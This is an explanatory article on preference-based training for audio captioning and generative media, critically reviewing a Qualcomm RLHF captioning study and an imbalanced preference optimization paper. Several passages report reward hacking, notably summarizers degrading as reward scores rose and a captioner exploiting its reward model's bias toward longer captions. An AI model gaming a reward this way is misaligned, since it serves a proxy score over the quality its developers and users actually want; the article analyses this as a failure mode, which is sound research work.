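# Preference alignment for audio captioning and other generative media beyond text

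## How text models are trained on preferences, and what sound and images add

Preference alignment methods train a generative model on judgements of which outputs are better. The training data usually consists of preference pairs, each containing two outputs for the same input and a label that marks the better one. Chatbot developers made these methods routine after 2022. Researchers have since applied them to models that describe sounds in words and to models that produce sound effects, music, speech, images and video. The work on audio is still new. Broukhim, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Based Learning in Audio Applications*, screened about 500 papers from a keyword search and its follow-up citations, and found 30 that applied preference learning to audio.

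Nearly all of the machinery comes from text, and it is easiest to learn there.

### Comparing instead of writing

The straightforward way to adapt a language model is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good answers and training makes the model more likely to reproduce them word by word. But good answers are slow to write, and imitation gives the model no examples of what to avoid. Comparing answers helps with both problems. A core intuition of the field, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026), is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. With sound, the difference is even larger. Almost anyone can say which of two clips sounds more like rain on a tin roof, but few people could record or synthesise the ideal ten seconds of it.

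Raters are asked to compare two answers rather than score each out of ten because people use such scales inconsistently. Broukhim and colleagues explain that a rater with no fixed reference tends to score each item against the ones that came before it. In a direct comparison, the rater has the reference in view. However, the resulting label doesn't indicate how good the preferred answer is, and both answers may be wrong.

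A pile of such choices is not yet a quantity that an algorithm can maximise. The standard bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every output has a hidden score r and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives 50%. A gap of 0.405 gives 60%, since exp(0.405) is about 1.5 and 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. A gap of 2.2 gives 90%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities.

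The formula also makes strong assumptions about preferences. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the score gaps add up to 0.81, so A must beat C 69% of the time. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits. And if half of the listeners love a clip that the other half hate, the fitted gap is near zero, the same as if no one had a preference.

### The RLHF loop

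Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began outside language, with people choosing between clips of simulated robots and of programs playing Atari games. Its best-known text version is InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT in three steps.

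The researchers first used supervised learning to fine-tune GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by a team of about 40 contractors. One copy of the resulting model becomes the policy, which later training continues to change. A second copy is frozen and serves as the reference model.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 preference pairs. From these the researchers trained a reward model, which is a language model whose last layer they had replaced with one that puts out a single number. For a pair with winner w and loser l, its training loss is

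−log σ(r(w) − r(l))

The loss is 0.51 if the reward model scores the winner 0.405 above the loser, and 0.92 if it scores the winner 0.405 below. Pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order therefore have the largest effect on the parameters.

The third step needs no new human labels. The policy answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and a policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the policy to make answers that score higher than expected more probable and those that score lower less probable. The actual score minus the expected score is called the advantage. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), in which another network, the value model, estimates the expected score. PPO also limits how much one batch of answers can change the probabilities.

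What the policy maximises is the score minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here π(y) is the probability of answer y under the policy, π₀(y) is its probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that is ten times as likely under the policy as under the reference model loses 0.23 points. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and most papers call this term the KL penalty. It keeps the policy close to the reference model because the reward model was trained only on answers like those the supervised model gives, and its scores for very different answers are unreliable. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

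The results made the method famous. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But two labelers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labelers they had not been trained on about 70% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure aligns a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, rather than with human values in general.

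### Direct preference optimization

The loop is awkward to run because it keeps several large models in memory and generates new text throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed algebraically that much of this is unnecessary.

For the penalised objective above, the ideal policy has a known form. It gives each answer the probability

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

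where Z is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt and makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute Z in practice. But solve the equation for the score instead:

r(y) = β log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in that difference the Z terms cancel. The policy's own probabilities, measured against those of the reference model, can therefore take the place of the reward model's score. Put into the reward model's loss, they give the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

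−log σ( β log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − β log(π(l) / π₀(l)) )

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Training then lowers the loss by making the winner more probable relative to the loser. For a pair to reach 60% with β at 0.1, the odds of the winner against the loser must grow to 57 times their value under the reference model. Spread over an answer of a hundred tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model writes one at a time), that is an increase of about 4% per token.

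DPO removes the reward model, the value model and the sampling of new answers. It trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, using a frozen reference model, so training resembles ordinary supervised learning. It keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption and the drift penalty by building both into the loss.

DPO has two drawbacks. Training is offline, so the judged answers stay the same while the policy changes. The loss also rewards only the margin between winner and loser, so the winner's probability can fall as long as the loser's falls faster. Lambert describes this as a common pattern, and the lost probability may go to answers that nobody has judged. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, but the later comparisons Lambert reviews put it slightly behind online reinforcement learning. Lambert adds that the starting model and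 the data matter far more than the choice among DPO's variants.

The DPO loss requires computing π(y), the probability of a whole output, and this requirement becomes important outside text. For a language model, π(y) is easy to compute by multiplying the probabilities of the output's tokens.

### Group relative policy optimization

A different economy came from mathematics. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which keeps the online loop of RLHF but drops the value model. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and the group's average reward serves as the expected score. The advantage of answer i is

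A(i) = (r(i) − group mean) / group standard deviation

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a checker that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a model produces four answers and only the first is right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage, so the update makes the first answer more probable and the other three less probable. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no learning signal.

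Dividing by the standard deviation is contested because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly every answer gets the same reward. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips this step, which changes the advantages in the example to +0.75 and −0.25. The original algorithm also includes a drift penalty, but *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits it and scores answers with a rule-based checker. Leaving out the penalty is easier to justify with a fixed rule than with a learned reward model, whose scores become unreliable on unfamiliar outputs.

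With 64 answers per question, GRPO raised the DeepSeekMath model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%. GRPO doesn't require human preferences, because the reward can come from a rule, an automatic metric or another AI model instead of a reward model fitted to people's choices. When a paper on sound or video reports training with GRPO, the source of the reward is therefore the first thing to look up.

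### Reward hacking and current practice

All of these methods optimise a proxy for quality, which can lead to reward hacking, where the reward score rises but the quality it was meant to measure does not. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) is an early example in text. It trained a reward model on human choices between summaries, then optimised policies against that model to different degrees. Light optimisation produced summaries that people liked better. Further optimisation made them worse while the predicted scores kept rising, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference. The same thing happened when the paper optimised ROUGE, which counts word overlap with a reference summary. The drift penalty slows reward hacking but does not stop it.

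By 2026 the InstructGPT recipe had become one stage among several. In Lambert's account, training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning by RLHF or DPO comes next and mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to put into a rule. The third stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Several laboratories now train specialist models through these stages, then combine their skills in one final model by training it to match the specialists' token probabilities on text it has generated itself.

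AI models now also do much of the judging that people once did. Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while a label from an AI model costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says that human labels are noisy but have little systematic bias, whereas AI labels are consistent but pass the judge's biases on to every model trained on them.

### Captioning: sound in, text out

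Extending preference training beyond text depends first on whether the new medium is the model's input or its output. In audio captioning, the model receives an audio clip as input and writes a sentence such as "a dog barks while rain falls on a roof". In a typical audio-language model, an encoder turns the clip into a series of vectors, and a large language model takes these as input along with the written instruction. The output is text, and its probability is still a product of token probabilities, so DPO and GRPO apply almost unchanged.

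The GRPO formula above can be used unchanged with video input. *READ More than What You See* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train models to write audio descriptions, the narration that tells blind audiences what is happening on screen in a film. The reward is mainly ROUGE overlap with a human-written description, with small bonuses for suitable length, correct format and a good fit with the neighbouring descriptions. On one standard set of films, the best model scored 40.0 on the caption metric CIDEr, against 28.2 for the best earlier system. Reinforcement learning probably does not account for all of the improvement. The team trained every parameter of a recent model, whereas earlier work had mostly tuned a small connector between frozen parts. The reward also favours high CIDEr scores, because ROUGE and CIDEr both count words shared with human-written descriptions.

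Work on audio captions often uses the automatic metrics CIDEr and FENSE. CIDEr compares a caption with several human reference captions by the short word sequences they share, giving more weight to sequences that are rare across the dataset. "A vehicle drives by" therefore scores close to zero against "a car passes", although the two mean the same thing. FENSE handles such paraphrases by comparing sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning. It also sharply lowers a caption's score if a classifier detects a fluency error, such as an incomplete or repetitive sentence.

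CLAP is a pair of encoders, one for sound and one for text, trained to give a clip and its description nearby vectors in a shared space. The CLAPScore is the similarity between the two vectors, so it requires no reference caption. Researchers use it to evaluate both captions and generated sound. Any of these metrics can also be used as a training reward, but it is then no longer an independent check on the result.

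### Generation: tokens, diffusion and flow matching

In generation, the sound or image is the model's output. A user types "rain on a tin roof" and the model produces the sound or the picture. Preferences can be collected naturally as people use the product. Image services such as Midjourney show several pictures for each prompt, and according to Lambert, the companies train on which one the user picks. The difficulty is that some models offer no easy way to compute the probability of an output.

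Generators that work with audio tokens are the most similar to text models. A neural codec, a learned compression program, cuts the waveform into short frames and approximates each frame with one or more entries, or tokens, from a fixed codebook. A language model then predicts the tokens in order from the user's prompt, and the codec's decoder turns them back into sound. Because the model gives each token a probability, the text formulas for DPO and GRPO apply directly. However, a single preference label has to cover a long sequence. A codec with 75 frames a second and eight tokens per frame turns ten seconds of audio into 6,000 tokens.

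Developers train a diffusion model by mixing a random amount of noise into a real image or sound and having a network predict that noise from the noisy version and its text description. To generate, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, often over dozens of steps, until a clean image or sound is left. Most systems do this on a compressed version of the signal to save computation. Countless sequences of denoising steps can lead to the same image, and computing its exact probability would require summing over all of them, which is impractical. This makes the ratio π(y) / π₀(y) in the DPO loss impractical to compute too, so researchers who adapted DPO to images had to replace it with a comparison of denoising errors.

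Flow matching is closely related to diffusion but has a simpler training target. Training uses a straight line from a random noise sample to a real example, so the point at time t is (1 − t) × noise + t × example. The direction along this line is always example − noise, and the network learns to predict it from the current point, the time and the text prompt. Generation starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps from t = 0 to t = 1. In the usual form, only the starting noise is random. The steps that follow are deterministic, so they have no probabilities for a policy-gradient method to raise or lower. Adaptations of GRPO to these models therefore commonly add randomness to the steps.

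Judging the output is harder to automate than judging captions, because there is seldom one correct recording to compare it with. Broukhim and colleagues point out that automatic measures often disagree. For example, a transcription program can transcribe synthetic speech perfectly even when it sounds robotic. Researchers therefore still rely on the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' or viewers' ratings, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. MOS is an absolute rating, so it has all the weaknesses that led researchers to use comparisons instead, and scores from two separate listening tests can rarely be compared reliably.

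## Audio captions trained on human choices: the Qualcomm experiment

Audio captioning is a good first test of whether RLHF carries over from text to sound, because a captioner's output is text. Hegde, Mahfuz and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm ran that test in *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025). Like InstructGPT's developers, they trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning, but at a tiny fraction of the scale. They submitted the paper to ICASSP 2026, a signal-processing conference.

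The captioner has about 15 million parameters, compared with 1.3 billion in the small InstructGPT model. An audio encoder turns the clip into features, and a transformer decoder generates the caption from them. Hegde and colleagues first trained the captioner with supervised learning on 80,000 of Qualcomm's own captioned clips. The resulting model is the baseline for judging later training.

Members of the same team had already tried to improve a very similar captioner without human votes. Mahfuz, Guo and Visser (2022), in *Improving Audio Captioning Using Semantic Similarity Metrics*, added a term to the training loss that pulled the meaning of each caption towards that of a human-written reference. On AudioCaps, a public collection of ten-second clips, the average similarity rose only from 0.545 to 0.555. The method also requires a human-written caption for every training clip, whereas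 a reward model that has learned from people's choices can score captions for clips that nobody has described.

### The human choices

The public votes come from *Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), which introduced FENSE. Four raters first scored single captions from 1 to 4, and they agreed poorly. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.23 on AudioCaps and 0.18 on Clotho, a second public collection with longer clips. When raters compared two captions instead, kappa rose to 0.33 on AudioCaps and 0.48 on Clotho.

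The comparisons cover 1,671 pairs for AudioCaps and 1,750 for Clotho, but only 250 clips from each. Some of the choices are easy, because one pair for every clip sets a correct human caption against a human caption for another clip. More than half of the pairs consist of two machine captions, all from captioning systems of 2021 or earlier. A reward model trained on these votes therefore learns from at most 500 clips and from no captions by the model it will later score.

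Hegde and colleagues report keeping only the pairs on which all four raters agreed, which were 1,473 from AudioCaps (88% of the published pairs) and 1,555 from Clotho (89%). This seems inconsistent with the kappas. If all four raters had agreed on 88% of pairs, any two of them would have agreed at least 90% of the time, and kappa would be 0.8 or more if the two options were chosen about equally often. The counts fit much better if the team discarded only ties. For AudioCaps, if 12% of pairs were two-against-two splits and kappa was 0.33, all four raters would have agreed on roughly 37% of pairs.

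A later dataset provides similar evidence. For *BRACE*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) had three annotators compare captions for AudioCaps clips and measured a kappa of 0.38. At least two annotators chose the same caption, and none chose the other, on only 54.1% of the pairs. The labels behind the Qualcomm reward model are probably much noisier than their description suggests.

The team also had 4,424 preference pairs of its own, which are not public.

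### A reward model built on CLAP

The reward model takes a clip and a caption and returns one number. The encoders of LAION-CLAP, a publicly available version of CLAP, turn the clip and the caption into a vector each. Joined end to end, the two vectors make 1,024 numbers, and a small neural network maps these to a score. Hegde and colleagues clamp the score between 0.01 and 0.99 so that no caption can earn an extreme reward. The training loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with one addition, a multiplier of 5 on the score gap between the winner w and the loser l:

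−log σ(5 × (r(w) − r(l)))

The multiplier makes up for the clamp, which limits the gap between two scores to 0.98. Without the multiplier, a gap of 0.98 would give a win probability of only 73%. The multiplier of 5 raises that to 99.3%, and gives 62% for a gap of 0.1.

An ordinary CLAPScore needs no votes or extra network, but it measures only how closely the two vectors point in the same direction, and it tracks listeners' judgements weakly. When Guo and colleagues used LAION-CLAP similarity to choose between two machine captions for AudioCaps clips, the method reached an F1 score of 65 out of 100 against the human choices, even after they had removed the pairs on which annotators disagreed. A network trained on votes can learn that people dislike unnatural phrasing even when a caption gets every sound right. But it only reweighs what is in the two vectors, so it can't restore details of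 the sound that the encoders lost.

Unlike most work on captioning rewards, this experiment bases its score on human choices. Other teams have instead used CIDEr, CLAP similarity or a language model's output. Zhou and colleagues had shown that CIDEr is a poor substitute for human judgment. It matched people's choice between two machine captions 61% of the time on AudioCaps and 56% on Clotho, where guessing would give 50%.

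### Self-critical sequence training

The team trained the captioner on these scores using self-critical sequence training, a policy-gradient method older than RLHF for chatbots. *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (2016) introduced it for describing photographs, with CIDEr as the reward, and raised the best CIDEr score on a standard test from 104.9 to 114.7.

The captioner writes two captions for each clip. For the greedy caption g, it takes the most probable word at every step. For the sampled caption s, it draws each word at random according to the probabilities. The reward model scores both, and the gradient of the loss is

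−(r(s) − r(g)) × ∇ log π(s)

∇ log π(s) is the direction to move the parameters to make the sampled caption more probable. Training moves them in that direction if the sampled caption scores higher than the greedy caption, and in the opposite direction if it scores lower.

For a clip of a growling dog, the greedy caption might be "a dog barks", with a score of 0.55, and the sampled caption "a dog growls", with a score of 0.70, so the advantage is +0.15. Suppose the captioner had given the last word a 60% probability of being "barks", 30% "growls" and 10% "whines". These probabilities come from raw values called logits, one for each word. The gradient raises the logit of "growls" by 0.15 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.105. It lowers the logit of "barks" by 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 and that of "whines" by 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.015. If the logits moved by exactly these amounts, "growls" would rise from 30% to 34% and "barks"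 would fall from 60% to 56%. Real steps are far smaller, as Hegde and colleagues used a learning rate of one in a million. They went through the data 100 times.

Subtracting the greedy score makes the gradient estimate less noisy without changing its average. The probabilities of all possible captions add up to one, so any change that raises some of them must lower others by the same total. The average of ∇ log π(s) over the captioner's own samples is therefore zero, and it stays zero when multiplied by a fixed number such as the greedy score. Without the subtraction, training would push up the probability of every sampled caption with a positive score, including bad ones, and only a large number of samples would correct for this.

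The greedy caption replaces PPO's value model and requires generating one more sentence. It is also what a user would get under greedy decoding, so a sample has a positive advantage only if it scores higher than the model's current output. *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) got better results without extra computation by comparing each of several samples with the average of the others. This baseline is close to the group average in GRPO, which appeared four years later.

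### Longer captions and the penalty

The captioner soon found a weakness in the reward model: longer captions scored higher, whether or not they were better. To counter this, Hegde and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward. A caption of length L that runs past an expected length Lₑ loses

λ × (L − Lₑ)² / L

where λ sets the strength. They set the expected length to 13, with a strength of 0.4 for AudioCaps and 1.0 for the company's data. On AudioCaps, a caption of length 20 therefore loses 0.4 × 49 / 20 = 0.98. The reward runs from 0 to 1, so this wipes out nearly all of even a perfect score. At length 16 the penalty is only about 0.2. On the company's data, length 20 costs 2.45, more than twice the full range of the reward.

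The penalty limits caption length without removing the reward model's bias towards longer captions, and the limit leaves room for padding. Human captions in the training data average about 8 words for AudioCaps and 11 for Clotho, according to word counts on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. In one published example, the baseline's caption described a man talking "while a person is snoring". After preference training, the caption became "A man is talking while there is a continuous buzzing of an insect". This corrects the error, since the human captions for the clip mention bees, but the new caption is wordy, at exactly 13 words. One example can't show how common such wordiness is.

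Reward hacking through length is also a familiar problem in text models. The Qualcomm team cites *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) for its length penalty. The paper's current version tests other remedies and recommends keeping the reward within fixed bounds, whereas the length penalty grows without limit. With an unmodified reward, a small chatbot's answers more than doubled in length, and an AI judge preferred them to the starting model's answers in only 0.4% of comparisons. When Fu and colleagues passed the reward through a logistic function, so that very high scores added little, the model won 71% of comparisons after a correction for length.

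### What people preferred

Hegde and colleagues had four annotators listen to ordinary and "challenging" clips from both AudioCaps and the company's data. For each clip, the annotators chose between the baseline's caption and the preference-trained model's, shown in random order. The table compares the preference-trained model's win rates from these human votes with those from the reward model. The intervals are rough 95% ranges calculated from the number of votes.

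| Test clips | Human win rate | Rough interval | Reward model's win rate | Overstatement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioCaps, ordinary | 47.97% | 43–53% | 51.80% | 3.8 points | 0.445 |
| AudioCaps, challenging | 53.93% | 49–59% | 59.14% | 5.2 points | 0.435 |
| Proprietary, ordinary | 53.41% | 49–58% | 64.51% | 11.1 points | 0.406 |
| Proprietary, challenging | 59.11% | 55–64% | 69.88% | 10.8 points | 0.417 |

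The kappas are respectable for this kind of task. With two options chosen about equally often, they correspond to agreement between two annotators on 70 to 72% of pairs, close to the 73% among OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT.

The intervals assume 250 pairs for each test set, the number the team gives for its human comparison. Four annotators supply at most 1,000 votes per set. If these votes were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 points. But votes on the same pair tend to agree, so 1,000 votes carry about as much information as 430 to 450 independent ones, and the margin grows to nearly 5 points. Discarding ties widens it further. If the 250 pairs were instead spread over all four sets, the margins would double.

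By this calculation, people clearly preferred the new model only on the challenging proprietary clips. They also chose it more often on challenging AudioCaps clips and ordinary proprietary clips, and chose the baseline slightly more often on ordinary AudioCaps clips, but all three of these results are compatible with no difference between the models.

Hegde and colleagues attribute the AudioCaps result to a shortage of preference data. Their one piece of evidence is that the human win rate rose from 43.55% with a reward model trained on 1,178 AudioCaps pairs to 47.97% when Clotho pairs were added, for a total of 2,422. (Both totals are 80% of the pairs the team kept, so it probably held back the rest for testing.) The increase fits their explanation, but the 4.4-point difference is within the margin of error, and both policies won less than half of their comparisons.

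The 47.97% figure also appears in the main results, so the reward model behind the AudioCaps tests apparently used only public votes. The better results on proprietary clips may then come from the 4,424 extra pairs, from votes on clips more like the test clips, or from both, but the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

### How the challenging clips were chosen

The claim that preference training helps most where the baseline fails is based on higher win rates on challenging clips. For AudioCaps, the team chose the clips with the baseline's lowest FENSE scores, which favours almost any other model.

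If two captioners each describe 80% of clips correctly and make their mistakes independently, the second will still be right on 80% of the clips that the first gets wrong, and will look far superior on them. Choosing the clips by the second captioner's mistakes would reverse the result. In practice the effect is smaller, because some clips are hard for every model and the preference-trained captioner was developed from the baseline and shares many of its errors, but it could still easily produce a win rate of 54%. A fair test would choose the hard clips with a third captioner, or with human ratings of the audio alone. Hegde and colleagues describe challenging cases in general as those where the baseline fails to give accurate or natural captions, so the same bias probably affects their strongest result, the 59% on proprietary clips.

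FENSE can also score correct captions too low. It divides a caption's score by ten if its error detector is more than 90% confident that the caption contains a fluency error. The detector worked well on the captions Zhou and colleagues built it for, where 97% of those it flagged had an error. It did much worse on captions from the Qualcomm team's earlier captioner. Mahfuz and colleagues found that it often reported a missing verb in correct captions such as "a man is speaking" and "a dog is growling". The published examples suggest that the newer baseline produces captions in the same style, so some of the "challenging" clips may be ones where the detector wrongly flagged a good caption.

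### The reward model against the voters

The reward model overestimated the new captioner's win rate on all four test sets, by an average of 7.7 points. On ordinary AudioCaps clips, it also picked the wrong winner.

Some of this overstatement would appear even with a perfect reward model, because annotators' mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%, while the reward model's choice for each pair is fixed. Suppose that one caption in every pair really is better and that each annotator spots it 82% of the time, which would produce kappas like those in the table. A true win rate of 69.9% would then appear in the votes as 62.7%. The actual figure was 59.1%. Across the four test sets, the same calculation accounts for about half of the overstatement. Reward hacking is a natural explanation for the rest, since the captioner was trained for 100 passes over the data to score well on the same reward model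 that now grades it. With margins of this size, chance could also have contributed.

Hegde and colleagues argue that their reward model follows human judgement more closely than existing metrics do. They score each metric by its distance from the human win rates, so lower is better. The reward model gets 4.19, and plain sentence similarity, which uses no preference data, gets 4.35. With four test sets, a difference of 0.16 means very little. The reward model's real advantage over sentence similarity is that it doesn't need a reference caption.

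The figure of 4.19 also makes the distance look smaller than it is. It is the square root of the summed squared gaps, divided by four. The usual root-mean-square error divides by four before taking the root, which gives 8.4 points for the same gaps.

The training votes may also overlap with the test clips. Zhou and colleagues used AudioCaps clips with five reference captions each, and only the validation and test clips in AudioCaps have five. Unless the team removed the test clips, the reward model could have been trained on some of them. That would make it look more accurate on AudioCaps than it would be on new sounds.

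### The comparison with supervised training

According to the abstract in both versions of the paper, the method's performance is "comparable to supervised approaches with ground-truth data". If so, developers could replace written captions with cheaper votes.

The evidence is a small side experiment in which Hegde and colleagues fine-tuned the baseline with supervised learning and had two annotators compare its captions with those of the preference-trained model, using 100 pairs for each dataset. They show the outcome in a chart but give no win rates when discussing it. They write that supervised fine-tuning benefited from the paired captions and led to "improved performance", and that the preference-trained model "remains competitive". With so few votes, the margin of error is 8 to 10 percentage points. A model that truly lost 57% of its comparisons could easily appear tied, so the result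 can't establish that the two methods are equally good.

The supervised baseline also trained on different kinds of captions for the two datasets. It used the human captions in the training set for AudioCaps, and for the proprietary data it used the winning caption from each preference pair, which was only the better of two.

The claim to need no ground-truth captions applies only to the last stage, reinforcement learning, in which the captioner receives only audio. Before that, the captioner was trained on 80,000 captioned clips, and the CLAP encoders were trained on large collections of sounds paired with text. Many of the public votes also concern captions that people wrote. The experiment shows that votes can steer a captioner already trained on written captions, with a clear benefit on one of the four test sets.

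## Two captioning models judged by human referees: imbalanced preference optimization

The Qualcomm team collected thousands of human choices and trained a separate reward model on them. Zhou, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Advancing Audio-Based Text Generation with Imbalanced Preference Optimization*, tried to manage with a few hundred choices and no reward model. In their method, imbalanced preference optimization, two models describe the same clip and a listener, acting as referee, names the better caption. Each model then trains on its wins and losses. (The abbreviation IPO more often means identity preference optimization, a different algorithm. According to *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), its loss pulls the margin between winner and loser towards a fixed value.)

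The captions came from two audio-language models, Pengi and Qwen-Audio, and described clips from Clotho. Two listeners made 400 judgments in total, and Pengi won 41% of the comparisons. The team justifies the new data by saying the field had no open preference dataset, but this overlooks the roughly 3,400 caption comparisons behind FENSE.

### Why one captioner is not enough

Beam search on a single captioner, the obvious source of preference pairs for DPO, tends to produce nearly identical candidates. It keeps the few most probable partial captions at every word and ends with several complete ones. Labbé, Pellegrini and Pinquier (2022), in *Is my automatic audio captioning system so bad?*, print five candidates for a Clotho recording of rain, including "a heavy rain is falling on a roof" and "a heavy rain is falling on the roof". A listener would have no reason to prefer either one. The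 terms for the six shared opening words cancel in the DPO loss, so the pair would teach the model little more than a choice between "a" and "the".

Two different models produce captions that differ enough for a referee to judge between them. Captions within one model's beam are similar, so Zhou, Liu and Cao apply the referee's verdict on the top caption to all the other candidates in that beam. With a beam of five, the size they used for translation, they get ten labelled captions from one verdict and 4,000 from 400.

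The contest also produces ordinary preference pairs, since every clip has a winning and a losing caption. The team notes that DPO could use these pairs but reports no results for it, so it is unknown whether the new loss beats DPO when trained on the same verdicts. Hegde and colleagues also chose not to use DPO, which they consider less suited to concise captions.

### A loss without pairs

The loss judges each caption on its own. It comes from Kahneman–Tversky optimization, which Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO* for text models and which needs only a label of "good" or "bad" for each output. Zhou, Liu and Cao first compute an implicit reward:

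r(y) = (β / |y|) × log(π(y) / π₀(y))

This is the quantity that replaces the reward model's score in DPO, divided by the caption's length |y| in tokens. The loss is then

1 − σ(r(y) − z) for a good caption, and 1 − σ(z − r(y)) for a bad one.

The reference point z is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, recomputed for each training batch. Training lowers the loss by making good captions more probable and bad ones less probable, but it doesn't backpropagate gradients through z.

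In the paper's formula, β and the length shrink the reward r but not the reference point z. If the policy doubles the probability of every token in a caption, r rises from 0 to only 0.07 with β at 0.1. A drift of z = 3 is far larger, and it moves both kinds of caption onto a flat part of the logistic curve, where each has about a fifth of its initial effect on the parameters. With this formula, the reference point mostly slows further drift.

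The division by length comes from *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024). If training makes every token 10% more probable, the caption's log-probability rises by 0.76 for eight tokens and by 1.52 for sixteen. Without the division, the longer caption therefore gets twice the reward for the same change per token. With it, both get the same reward. When Meng, Xia and Chen removed the division from their method, their text model began to exploit length.

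Finally, β is 0.1 for captions that a listener judged and 0.05 for captions that have an inferred label or come from the rival model. The lower value halves the influence of these less certain captions at the start of training.

### Winning 2 rounds out of 10

A weak model has many more losses than wins to learn from, which is the imbalance in the method's name. In the paper's example, a model that wins 2 of 10 contests has two good captions and eight bad ones. It adds six of its rival's eight winning captions, so it trains on eight good captions and eight bad ones. Three quarters of the captions it learns to produce are therefore the rival's. Zhou, Liu and Cao acknowledge that this amounts to knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another.

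The stronger model has the opposite shortage and borrows bad captions. All the captions it learns to produce are its own.

The captioning contest was more even. If all 400 verdicts had a clear winner, Pengi won 164 and lost 236, so it would need 72 borrowed good captions to balance the two sets, and these would make up 31% of its good set. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead leave the data unchanged and give the rarer label more weight. With 2 wins and 8 losses, each win would count four to six times. Using this correction, they discarded 90% of the good examples for one text model and still got better results than with DPO.

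### Results on Clotho

The table gives CIDEr and SPICE, a metric that compares the objects, attributes and relations named in two captions.

| Verdicts | Pengi, CIDEr | Pengi, SPICE | Qwen-Audio, CIDEr | Qwen-Audio, SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.416 | 0.126 | 0.441 | 0.136 |
| 100 | 0.435 | 0.130 | 0.460 | 0.139 |
| 200 | 0.444 | 0.132 | 0.469 | 0.141 |
| 400 | 0.448 | 0.133 | 0.473 | 0.141 |
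| 400, without beam candidates | 0.440 | 0.130 | 0.447 | 0.138 |

More than half of the CIDEr gain comes from the first 100 verdicts. The successive gains are also identical for both models, at 0.019, 0.009 and 0.004. That is odd for two different captioners with different training sets, because randomness in training would usually produce at least small differences. The paper reports no repeated runs, so these figures need replication.

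According to the abstract, the stronger models reached new state-of-the-art results in both captioning and translation. The captioning claim is wrong. *SLAM-AAC* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) lists dedicated captioners with Clotho CIDEr scores of 0.488 and 0.506, and reports 0.515 for its own system.

In a blind test of captions from before and after training, people preferred the trained Pengi's captions 62.5% of the time and the trained Qwen-Audio's 58.5%. With 200 independent verdicts per model, the 95% intervals are about 56–69% and 52–65%, so both improvements are probably real. If two listeners instead judged the same 100 clips and agreed about as well as the Qualcomm annotators, Qwen-Audio's interval would widen to roughly 50–67%. The paper doesn't report how well listeners agreed or whether the people in the blind test had also supplied the training verdicts, as they had in the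 speech experiment.

### Does one verdict fit the whole beam?

The ablation shows that the beam candidates matter, especially for the stronger model. Without them, Pengi keeps three quarters of its CIDEr gain and Qwen-Audio less than a fifth. But adding the candidates also makes the training data five times larger, and the team doesn't say whether it kept the number of training steps equal. If it didn't, the difference could come from longer training rather than from correct labels.

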